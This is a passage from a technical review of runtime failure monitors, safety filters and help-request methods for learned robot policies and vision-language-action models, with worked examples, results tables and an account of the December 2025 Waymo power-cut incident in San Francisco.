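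FAIL-Detect, a 2025 comparison of monitors that need no failure data, found that two novelty detectors performed best. One, RND (random network distillation), trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The first network learns to do this only for familiar inputs, so a large mismatch indicates an unfamiliar input. The other, LogpZO, scores inputs with a generative model of normal data. Gu and colleagues point out that FAIL-Detect tested only policies trained for a single task.

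### Policies that plan ahead

Most of these monitors are for robot arms that grasp, stack or fold things. The policies learn by imitating demonstrations. Many are *generative*, meaning they draw their actions from a learned distribution. They often output an *action chunk*, a plan for the next several steps, then carry out part of it and plan again.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy of this kind, built on a network already trained on images and text. It receives camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "Place the carrot in the bowl." OpenVLA outputs one action at a time as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π₀ and its successor π₀.₅ start from random numbers and refine them into an action chunk, while the variant π₀-FAST produces its chunks as tokens. Gu and colleagues give success rates for such models of up to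 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones.

### Comparing successive plans

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, which needs no failure data and has separate checks for two kinds of failure. One check, STAC, is for erratic behaviour. The other uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, and is meant to detect when the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress.

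If a policy plans 16 steps, carries out 8 and plans again, both plans cover steps 9 to 16. STAC samples many versions of each plan and measures the statistical distance between the two sets over the steps they share. It compares two sets rather than measuring the variety within one because a policy may have two equally good ways to grasp a cup. Both sets then contain both grasps, so the distance between them stays small.

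In the running example, this check can detect changed physics without a dynamics model. Suppose the policy plans two corrections at a time. At deviation s it plans −s and then 0, because with b = 1 the first correction should bring the robot back to its line. The robot actually arrives at s', so the new plan begins with −s' where the old one had 0. The disagreement has the same size as the residual of a dynamics model with b = 1, and its variance rises from 1 on concrete to 2.78 at b = 1.8. This works only because the second correction in the old plan was based on the expected result of the first.

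Agia tested Sentinel on policies that closed a box or covered an object in simulation, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair. Gu and colleagues later tested STAC on VLAs without Sentinel's check on progress, so their results don't measure Sentinel as a whole. They used 10 samples per decision instead of the original 256 because sampling a large model repeatedly is slow. On tasks held out from the monitors' training, STAC's AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones was 0.85 with π₀-FAST but 0.48 with π₀, which is no better than chance. The small number of samples may partly explain the poor result.

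### Signs of failure inside the policy

Gu and colleagues' own monitor, also named SAFE, takes the policy's internal features as input. When they plotted these features for π₀-FAST in two dimensions, the features from failing runs of different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the features stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE takes the features from the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into an action, and passes them to a small network. One version, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It is trained to output 1 at every step of a failed run and 0 at every step of a successful one. The other version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Both train on successful and failed runs, labelled only by their outcome. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets an alarm threshold that varies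 with time, where α is the permitted share of successful runs that contain a false alarm.

The simulated tests used two benchmarks. LIBERO-10 has ten long tasks, of which Gu and colleagues held out three at random. SimplerEnv provided four tasks for each of two robots, with one held out for each. These are the AUROCs on the held-out tasks:

| Monitor | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π₀, LIBERO-10 | π₀, SimplerEnv |
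|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token of each action | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| LogpZO | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

SAFE does best on average, but its lead comes from OpenVLA and SimplerEnv. The comparison also doesn't settle whether monitors need failure data, because Gu and colleagues gave failure data to LogpZO and the nearest-neighbour method too. Both methods scored a step by the distance of its features from those of successful runs, minus their distance from those of failed runs.

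Pooling several tasks into one AUROC can overstate how well a monitor predicts failure. Suppose a policy succeeds on 90% of runs of an easy task and 30% of runs of a hard one, and each task makes up half the test. A monitor that only identifies the task, and gives every run of the hard task the same high failure score and every run of the easy task the same low one, has an AUROC of 0.81 without using any information about the robot's behaviour within a task. This shortcut is harder to use on held-out tasks, and it can't explain a result on a single task.

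It was also unavailable in the real-robot experiment, for which Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a Franka arm. SAFE-MLP again performed best, and SAFE-LSTM did about as well as the best nearest-neighbour method.

### Finding where a run went wrong

A robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and then miss the bowl. SAFE-LSTM's training would label the good grasp as failure along with the rest of the run. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to find the point where the run went wrong, still using only its outcome. Their monitor also reads a VLA's internal features and scores each step between 0 and 1. Its training objective has two parts:

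1. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin.
2. Within a failed run, the step with the sharpest rise in score counts as the start of the failure. The average score from that step onwards should exceed the average before it by another margin.

Suppose the monitor gives a failed run the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, and its highest score in a successful run is 0.3. With a margin of 1, the first part of the objective gives a loss of 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training will push the two highest scores further apart. The failed run's score rises most sharply at step 3. It averages 0.8 from that step on and 0.1 before it, which satisfies the second part if its margin is 0.2. The objective does not push up the scores of the first two steps.

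Park and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Chance is 0.5. Labelling every step with the run's outcome, with the rest of the setup unchanged, lowered balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 by about 19 percentage points. These are the results on held-out tasks:

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
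|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π₀.₅, VLABench (simulated) | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, cubes | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, kitchen objects | 0.878 | 0.972 |

The last two rows rest on 40 runs each. On VLABench, a nearest-neighbour method came close to Hide-and-Seek, at 0.704.

Park and colleagues also used the scores to choose actions. At each decision, they sampled several plans from π₀ and carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate on LIBERO-10 rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, which suggests that the score can separate better plans from worse ones before the robot acts.

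The accuracies are averages over three settings of α, from 15% to 25%, which allow many false alarms. Gu and colleagues write that a run whose score leaves the normal band can be declared a failure with nominal confidence 1 − α. But in 100 runs of a policy that succeeds 84% of the time, α = 20% permits about 17 false alarms, so about half of the alarms could be wrong even if the monitor caught all 16 failures. The limit on false alarms is only approximate on new tasks, because the threshold comes from old ones.

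### Predicting the result of a planned action

A robot holding a plate above the edge of a table may look fine in the camera image although its next movement will drop the plate. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore combine a monitor of the present with a forecast. ReAP uses camera images and planned actions but not the policy's internal features. It works as follows:

1. Train a detector to compress each image into a short list of numbers and turn the list into a risk score. The target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.
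2. Freeze the detector. Train a predictor that takes the present list and the next few planned actions, and outputs the list that should describe the scene afterwards. The look-ahead is ten steps, or one for OpenVLA.
3. Before the robot acts, apply the frozen detector's scoring rule to the predicted list.
4. Raise an alarm if either the present risk or the predicted risk exceeds its own threshold, set from successful runs.

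The predictor uses the planned actions. Liu and colleagues found that replacing them with actions from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's *time-weighted accuracy* with OpenVLA from 0.683 to 0.618. This metric works like balanced accuracy but gives less credit for later alarms, so a failure caught 40% of the way through a run receives 0.6 of the full credit.

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with monitors that learn only from successful runs, including FIPER, which combines the novelty of the observation with uncertainty about the action. They tested the first two policies on LIBERO-10 and the others on eight tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. The monitors had been trained on the same tasks. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, followed by the average time of the first alarm in failed runs as a fraction of the run. A missed failure counts as 1.

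| Monitor | Learns from failures? | OpenVLA | π₀ | π₀.₅ | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| LogpZO | No | 0.53 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| FIPER | No | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.38 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.77 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.78 / 0.59 |

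On familiar tasks, novelty can be a good proxy for failure. FIPER is more accurate than ReAP with OpenVLA and π₀.₅, and RND matches ReAP with π₀. ReAP is much more accurate only with Fast-WAM. Its main advantage is usually that it raises alarms earlier. With OpenVLA, its first alarm comes on average a third of the way through a failed run, while FIPER's comes four-fifths of the way through. The SAFE-MLP row understates the method's accuracy because Liu and colleagues trained it with their rising targets. With its original targets, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA was 0.80, but its alarms came near the end of the run.

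The evidence on new tasks is mixed. In Park and colleagues' experiments with OpenVLA, the score of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.670 on familiar tasks to 0.513 on held-out ones, while Hide-and-Seek's fell only from 0.852 to 0.834. Liu and colleagues held out three LIBERO-10 tasks, on which ReAP scored 0.677, barely above RND's 0.661. They set the thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks, which should have made the test easier. No one has compared ReAP and Hide-and-Seek on the same runs, so their published scores don't show which is better.

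Raising an alarm when either threshold is exceeded catches more failures but weakens the limit on false alarms. If each part has a false-alarm rate of at most 15%, the combined rate can reach 30%. In one OpenVLA test at that setting, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes, or 28%. The forecast alone accounted for 17 of the failures caught and 7 of the false alarms. With π₀, ReAP raised only 3 false alarms in 90 successful runs.

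Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, with a separate monitor for each task and 40 test runs per task. Its time-weighted accuracy was 0.818 for stacking plates and 0.718 for picking up cubes, the highest of the seven monitors on both tasks. For folding cloth it was 0.603, slightly below SAFE-MLP's 0.624. The alarms did not stop the robot, so the experiment did not measure whether they could prevent accidents.

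### How early the warnings come

Measuring warning time requires deciding when a failure began. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark that moment in videos of failed LIBERO-10 runs. Four researchers reviewed 76 of the videos and agreed with the mark in 91% of their ratings, though seeing the mark first may have influenced them. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked moment by 2% to 8% of the run's length on average. On OpenVLA's held-out tasks, SAFE-MLP's alarms came 27% of the run's length after it.

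Liu and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the same purpose. ReAP's alarms were early by about 8% of the run with OpenVLA and 5% with π₀. A failed run lasted 535 frames, so the average lead was about 43 frames with OpenVLA and 24 with π₀.

These averages leave out the failures that ReAP missed, about a fifth of the total with each policy. Some of the alarms they count as timely warnings may also be unfounded, because a monitor that raises false alarms in 15% of successful runs probably raises some early in runs that later fail.

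ReAP's detector had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.671 with OpenVLA when its threshold depended on a run's relative progress, compared with 0.535 when the threshold depended on the number of steps since the start. But a robot can calculate its relative progress during a run only if it knows how long the run will last.

### Whether confidence matches success

A VLA that produces actions as tokens assigns each token a probability, which can be read as its confidence. The experiments above tested whether failed runs tend to have lower confidence than successful ones, not whether the confidence is calibrated. For OpenVLA, Gu and colleagues tried four measures based on token probabilities and got AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54. Park and colleagues also found such measures close to chance. With π₀-FAST, the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

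Token probabilities measure how typical each action is of the demonstrations, so there is little reason to expect them to match the chance that a whole task succeeds. Temperature scaling is unlikely to fix this mismatch. If confidence hardly differs between failed and successful runs, calibrating it would give nearly every run the same probability of success.

That probability would also go out of date. By Gu and colleagues' figures, if it stayed at the success rate for familiar tasks, it would be 20 to 60 percentage points too high on new tasks.

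Most learned monitors give scores between 0 and 1, but these scores are not probabilities of failure. Hide-and-Seek's training pushes the highest scores of failed and successful runs towards opposite ends of the scale. ReAP's training target halfway through a failed run is 0.5, even if the robot has already caused the failure, for example by breaking a plate.

SAFE-LSTM's score comes closest to a probability of failure, because the model is trained to predict the outcome of the run. According to Park and colleagues, however, its training gives failures and successes equal total weight, regardless of how often each occurs. If a policy fails on 16% of runs, an ideal score of 0.5 therefore means a 16% chance of failure. On a new task where the policy fails 55% of the time, the same score would mean a 55% chance, provided that failed and successful runs still look as they did before. Developers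 could correct for this only if they knew the new failure rate.

### What these monitors would do under new physics

The tests of SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and ReAP varied the tasks, instructions, objects and starting positions, and Liu and colleagues also moved ReAP from one policy to another. None of these changes altered the physics. Park and colleagues left their real robot undisturbed so that every failure came from the policy's own behaviour.

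Some failures under new physics would probably resemble earlier ones. If a gripper's pads became slippery, a cup would slide out much as cups did in earlier failed runs, and SAFE or Hide-and-Seek might recognise the failure. But they would have no sign of the slippery pads until the cup moved, and their alarms would not distinguish a single bad grasp from a change that will spoil every later grasp too.

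ReAP's forecast has a different weakness, because its predictor has learned what actions did under the old physics. In the running example, suppose b has changed to 2.2 and the robot is at s = 3.5, still within its 4 cm limit. A predictor trained at b = 1 predicts that the correction of −3.5 will return the robot to its line, with about a one in 16,000 chance of failure at the next step. But the robot will land around −4.2, and the chance of failure is 58%. The forecast would therefore not flag the action that causes the failure, and only the monitor of the present state could raise the alarm.

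Comparing each forecast with what then happens would let ReAP's predictor detect changed dynamics, as PEDM does. But a change in what the robot's actions do might be hard to detect this way. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor actions from the wrong run, its average error rose by only 7%, from 9.68 to 10.35, so most of the error has other causes.

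## Stopping, asking for help and falling back

An alarm helps only if the agent has something better to do than carry on. A robot can stop, ask a person for help, or switch to a simpler controller that keeps it safe without finishing the task. These responses can, for example, delay a delivery or take up a few minutes of an operator's time, so an agent that used them whenever it was slightly unsure would be of little use.

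### When to hand over

Let p be the probability that the agent fails if it continues, C the cost of a failure, and c the cost of handing over. The agent should hand over when

p · C > c

If a failure carries a loss of 100 and handing over a loss of 1, the agent should hand over when the probability of failure is above a threshold of 1%. Suppose it reports 0.5% when the true probability is 5%. It carries on, with an expected loss of 5 instead of 1. The opposite error does less harm with these losses. An agent that reports 5% when the true probability is 0.5% hands over for a loss of 1, when carrying on would have had an expected loss of 0.5. An error adds no loss if the reported and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. For example, an agent that reports 3% when the true probability is 20% still hands over.

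The rule requires a probability of failure, but most robot monitors produce scores that are not probabilities of failure. Developers would have to determine by experiment the score at which the failure rate passes 1%.

The failure probability also has to cover the same period as the hand-over. If a helper costs 1 per step, the robot that fails when it is more than 4 cm from its line should continue at b = 1.2, where it fails on about 0.009% of steps, and hand over at b = 1.8, where it fails on 1.6%. If a single cost of 1 covered help for the next 500 steps, the relevant figure would be the chance of failing at least once in those steps. This is about 3% even on concrete, so the robot should hand over from the start.

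### Planning for the worst model

An agent with an ensemble can respond to disagreement without stopping, by choosing a plan that none of the models considers bad. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, developed this idea for cars under the name *robust imitative planning* (RIP). They trained several networks on recordings of an expert driver. Each network k estimates the probability qₖ(y|x) that the expert would follow the path y in the scene x. The car then looks for the path

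y* = arg max over y of [ minₖ log qₖ(y|x) + log p(goal|y) ]

The first term is the lowest score that any of the networks gives the path, and the second favours paths that end near the destination. A milder version uses the average score instead of the lowest.

Suppose three networks give path A log-probabilities of −1, −1 and −7, and all give path B −4. Ranking the paths by average puts A first, at −3 against −4, but ranking them by minimum puts B first, at −4 against −7, because one network's estimate makes an expert very unlikely to take A.

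Filos and colleagues trained the planners in one town of a driving simulator and tested them on kinds of road that the town did not have. These are the shares of journeys completed without an infraction, from 40 to 70 runs in each column:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
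| Most pessimistic network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Both cautious versions beat the single network on every kind of road, though they still failed on most roundabouts. The differences between the two versions are too small, compared with the standard errors, to show which is better.

For cases that planning alone cannot solve, Filos and colleagues added a request for help. Their adaptive version, AdaRIP, works as follows:

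1. Choose the best path as above.
2. Compute the variance of the networks' log-probabilities for that path.
3. If the variance exceeds a threshold, ask the expert for a path and follow it.
4. Add the expert's path to the training data and update the networks.

In the example, path A has a variance of 8 and path B a variance of 0, so a threshold of 5 would trigger a request for help only for A. The variance doesn't measure how low the log-probabilities are, so if every network rated the best available path as very unlike an expert's, the car would still follow it without requesting help.

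AdaRIP succeeded more often when it received more demonstrations. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which responds immediately and doesn't get tired as a human would. Filos and colleagues warn that the updated networks may forget what they learned earlier.

They assume that a separate controller can turn a planned path into the right steering, braking and throttle. On an icy road, that controller would be the part that failed, and because the networks evaluate only the path, its failure would not make their outputs differ. In the running example, pessimism helps if the members of an ensemble have learned different laws. If they have all learned b close to 1, the same problem arises, because the most pessimistic member's correction is practically the same as the others'.

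### Falling back while a safe state is in reach

A *fallback controller* abandons the task and acts only to avoid failure. It has to take over while failure is still avoidable, which can be well before anything looks wrong.

Suppose the ground slopes so that the robot's deviation s grows by half at each step, and the motor's push a can be at most 1 in either direction. Without noise, the next deviation is s' = 1.5s + b·a, where b is the motor's strength. With b = 1, the strongest correction just holds the robot at 2 cm, because 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. At 2.4 cm the robot is still well within its 4 cm limit, but failure is already unavoidable, since even the strongest correction at every step takes it to 2.6, 2.9, 3.35 and then 4.03 cm. The fallback controller therefore has to take over by 2 cm. If the motor weakens to b = 0.6, it has to take over by 1.2 cm, so a switch set at 2 cm comes too late.

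Control engineers find such points by *reachability analysis*. Let ℓ(s) be the margin to failure, here 4 cm minus the distance from the line. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from s onwards if it uses the best possible controller. If V(s) is negative, failure is certain. A *safety filter* computes V for the state that the next planned action is expected to produce. It lets the action through if V is above a small threshold and otherwise substitutes the fallback controller's action.

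The calculation needs a model of the dynamics, which is hard to write down for a robot that sees through cameras. *Latent safety filters* use a learned world model that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. Such models can make dangerous mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump out of the region to a safe place, so a filter that used this model would let the car drive in.

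Their remedy, UNISafe, treats uncertainty as a hazard of its own. Several separately trained networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u measures the epistemic uncertainty. Conformal prediction on ordinary runs sets a limit ε for it. The margin then becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state and κ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the robot has failed in a known way or if the disagreement exceeds ε. Seo and colleagues then train V and the fallback policy inside the world model by reinforcement learning, so the fallback policy learns to keep away from both.

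In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the stack. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

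UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. The version in the last row, which does not separate epistemic uncertainty from ordinary randomness, failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that played Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

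Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation, which excludes most regime shifts. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested such a disturbance in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it was still below the limit when the car hit an obstacle. The networks had agreed on the old law, as the ensemble did in the running example at b = 1.8. The difference between the predicted and observed latent states, however, rose sharply on entry.

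Cao and Bansal base their own filter on that difference. It keeps a list of recent prediction errors and draws a ball around the next predicted state. The radius is set so that the errors should exceed it in only a chosen share α of steps. The filter uses the lowest V inside the ball. Suppose α is 20% and the robot in the running example plans to swing out to 2.5 cm to pass an obstacle. On concrete, 80% of the errors are below 1.28 cm, so the radius is 1.28 cm, the worst position in the ball is 3.78 cm, and the robot may proceed. If the errors come from b = 1.8, the radius is 2.14 cm, the worst position is 4.64 cm, and the filter falls back.

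The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a version of conformal prediction that corrects itself. After each step it updates a working level αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next ball larger. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in the experiments, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, whatever happens to the dynamics. This is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

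But Cao and Bansal cap the radius so that the filter does not consider states that make no physical sense, and errors under new physics can exceed the cap at every step. Their guarantee for the capped version assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which a regime shift violates. They also point out that the filter only reacts to errors. It can therefore prevent a failure only if the first large error occurs at an earlier step.

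On a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, they replayed 120 recorded sequences with each of four filters. When the arm suddenly jerked the pan, their filter and UNISafe both rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as theirs. In a more complex simulated task, UNISafe's disagreement exceeded the limit so often that the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled.

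All these filters share a weakness when the physics change, because the fallback policy was learned in the same world model as V. If a motor has been reversed, a fallback policy that learned to push the robot towards safety will push it towards danger. Cutting the power depends far less on knowing the dynamics.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Robots that take spoken or written instructions have a further reason to ask for help, because an instruction can be ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, in which a language model lists possible next actions and assigns each a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability reaches a threshold set by conformal prediction. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person. To keep the right action in 95% of cases, developers can take 99 instructions with a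 known right action, record the probability that the language model gave that action each time, and use the fifth-lowest as the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and someone asks for "the cup" when a red and a blue one are on the table. If the model gives the two cups probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, both pass the threshold and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, only the first passes and the robot fetches it. The 95% guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but the threshold may have to be lower, which leaves more actions to ask about.

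Later work has tried to reduce these needless questions. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a vision-language model guesses what the person might want, gives each guess a probability, and then judges the robot's options separately for each guess. If the person may have meant either the left or the right hole but every plan puts the block in the right-hand one, judging the options this way lowers the model's confidence that the robot can do what the person wants. The sets of options the method kept usually included the correct one, and the robot asked for help less often.

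A guarantee for each action can also be too weak for a long task. If the set contains the right action 95% of the time, independently at each step, it does so at every step of a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore uses complete runs to calibrate the threshold for asking for help, and counts whether the whole task succeeds. This also accounts for how an uncertain step changes later states.

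*INSIGHT* (2025) uses the token probabilities of a vision-language-action model to trigger requests for help. When researchers reduced these probabilities to a single score for OpenVLA, the score was close to useless. *INSIGHT* instead feeds the whole sequence of probabilities to a network that detects patterns over time. The most reliable version was trained on detailed labels, and conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline.

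KnowNo was designed to handle uncertainty about what a person wants, and a change in physics may not create that kind of uncertainty. For example, a robot with slippery gripper pads may be sure which cup to fetch but still drop it.

### What theory can promise when mistakes are final

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trying every action and remembering the results. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* uses a small problem to show why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent chooses once between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gives 0, and the agent has no way to tell beforehand which is which. No algorithm can do better than guess, and an agent that guesses wrong can't use what it learns to recover.

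Plaut's research agenda is to let such agents detect unfamiliar situations and then ask a person, called the *mentor*, or fall back on something safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the chance of surviving without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000. The paper proves that in general an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask at a rate that falls towards zero while its performance approaches the mentor's.

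Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents whose actions change the state, with infinitely many states and no resets. The result rests on three assumptions:

- When the agent asks, the mentor demonstrates an action for the current state.
- The agent can measure how far the current state is from those it has seen, and what it learned in one state carries over to another, less reliably the further apart they are. Plaut calls this *local generalization*.
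- The mentor's policy is simple enough to learn by the usual standards of learning theory.

The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks the mentor for help when the current state is too far from earlier ones. The number of questions and the *regret*, which is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, then both grow more slowly than the number of steps T. If the number of questions grew like √T, for instance, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

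Slow-growing regret is a strong requirement when mistakes are final. If the agent enters the bad state in the first half of the run and the mentor would have avoided it, the agent loses at least T/2 in reward. The chance of such an early mistake must therefore shrink towards zero as T grows. But regret is measured only against the mentor, so the result does not protect against a mistake that the mentor would also make.

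The assumption about similarity is the hardest to meet under changed physics. If the state leaves out friction, a robot on clear ice is at distance zero from states it has seen on concrete, so the distance does not prompt the algorithm to ask for help. Including the last few prediction errors in the state would put some distance between the two, but only after the robot had begun to slip. Plaut accepts that requiring exact distances is unrealistic and does not intend the algorithm for practical use.

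Liaw and Plaut proved a related result in 2026 for an agent without a mentor. At each step the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always earns 0. When it abstains, it does not find out what acting would have earned. The reward for acting is positive in the most familiar state and can change only gradually with distance from it. For example, if the reward is 1 there and falls by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, acting always earns a positive reward at distances below 2, and loses at most 2 at a distance of 6. The algorithm explores within a limited distance, which is larger for longer runs, and always abstains further out. Its regret, this time measured against the best possible policy, also grows more slowly than T if the states arrive independently from one fixed distribution, which they do not in a control loop.

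Experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin, have been less encouraging. Plaut describes tests by Czempin and colleagues (2026). In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent call a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level, and compared several triggers for the call by the score achieved at a given rate of asking.

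Two simple triggers worked best. With one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. With the other, it asked at random with a fixed chance at each step, so long levels were more likely to end with a request. An ensemble and a standard novelty detector did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Even the best triggers had only moderate success. Plaut notes that asking after a long time works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The rules of movement did not change, so the tests measure how well agents detect a misplaced goal rather than a change in physics.

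### When stopping or asking makes things worse

The hand-over rule above assumes that handing over removes the risk. If failure still follows with probability q, the agent should hand over when

(p − q) · C > c

With the earlier costs and q = 2%, the threshold rises from 1% to 3%. If q is larger than p, the agent should carry on even if handing over is free. A walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall, and a car that stops in a junction may be hit.

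Sometimes stopping only delays failure. With its motor reversed, the robot in the running example doubles its deviation at every correction and is more likely than not to be outside its 4 cm limit by the fourth step. If it stops correcting, noise alone carries it past the limit after about 20 steps on average, which is long enough only if help arrives quickly.

The value of help also depends on the helper. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) assumes that the robot can't directly observe the operator's skill or whether help would speed up the task at all. The robot learns from records of past runs to request help only when its recent progress and the results of earlier requests suggest that help will be useful.

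Robots can also send more requests than their helpers can answer. Suppose ten people look after 1,000 robots, each robot asks once every two hours, and an answer takes a minute. The robots make 500 requests an hour, and the helpers can answer 600. Then a single change, such as snow across a city, makes every working robot ask once every ten minutes. At 600 answers an hour, the helpers can keep only 100 robots working. The other 900 stand still, each waiting about 90 minutes for an answer. The threshold for asking was sensible for one robot, but it was set by assuming a fixed cost c, and c rises with the length of the queue.

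Plaut acknowledges that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor. He argues that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work if they cannot at least partly supervise them, although he expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The case shows what can happen when one event makes many cars in a large fleet request help at once. It doesn't test whether the cars can detect new dynamics, because the physics of driving stayed the same.

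Waymo gave its first explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours passed without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. It counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, which add up to at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. The count includes stops for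 other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave a harsher account after a public hearing in March 2026. It reported that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Its figure of at least 63 cars retrieved by hand agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also listed harm that was missing from both of Waymo's accounts. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. In its filing, Waymo mentioned two cars that emergency workers had moved and declined to speculate about the workers' experience.

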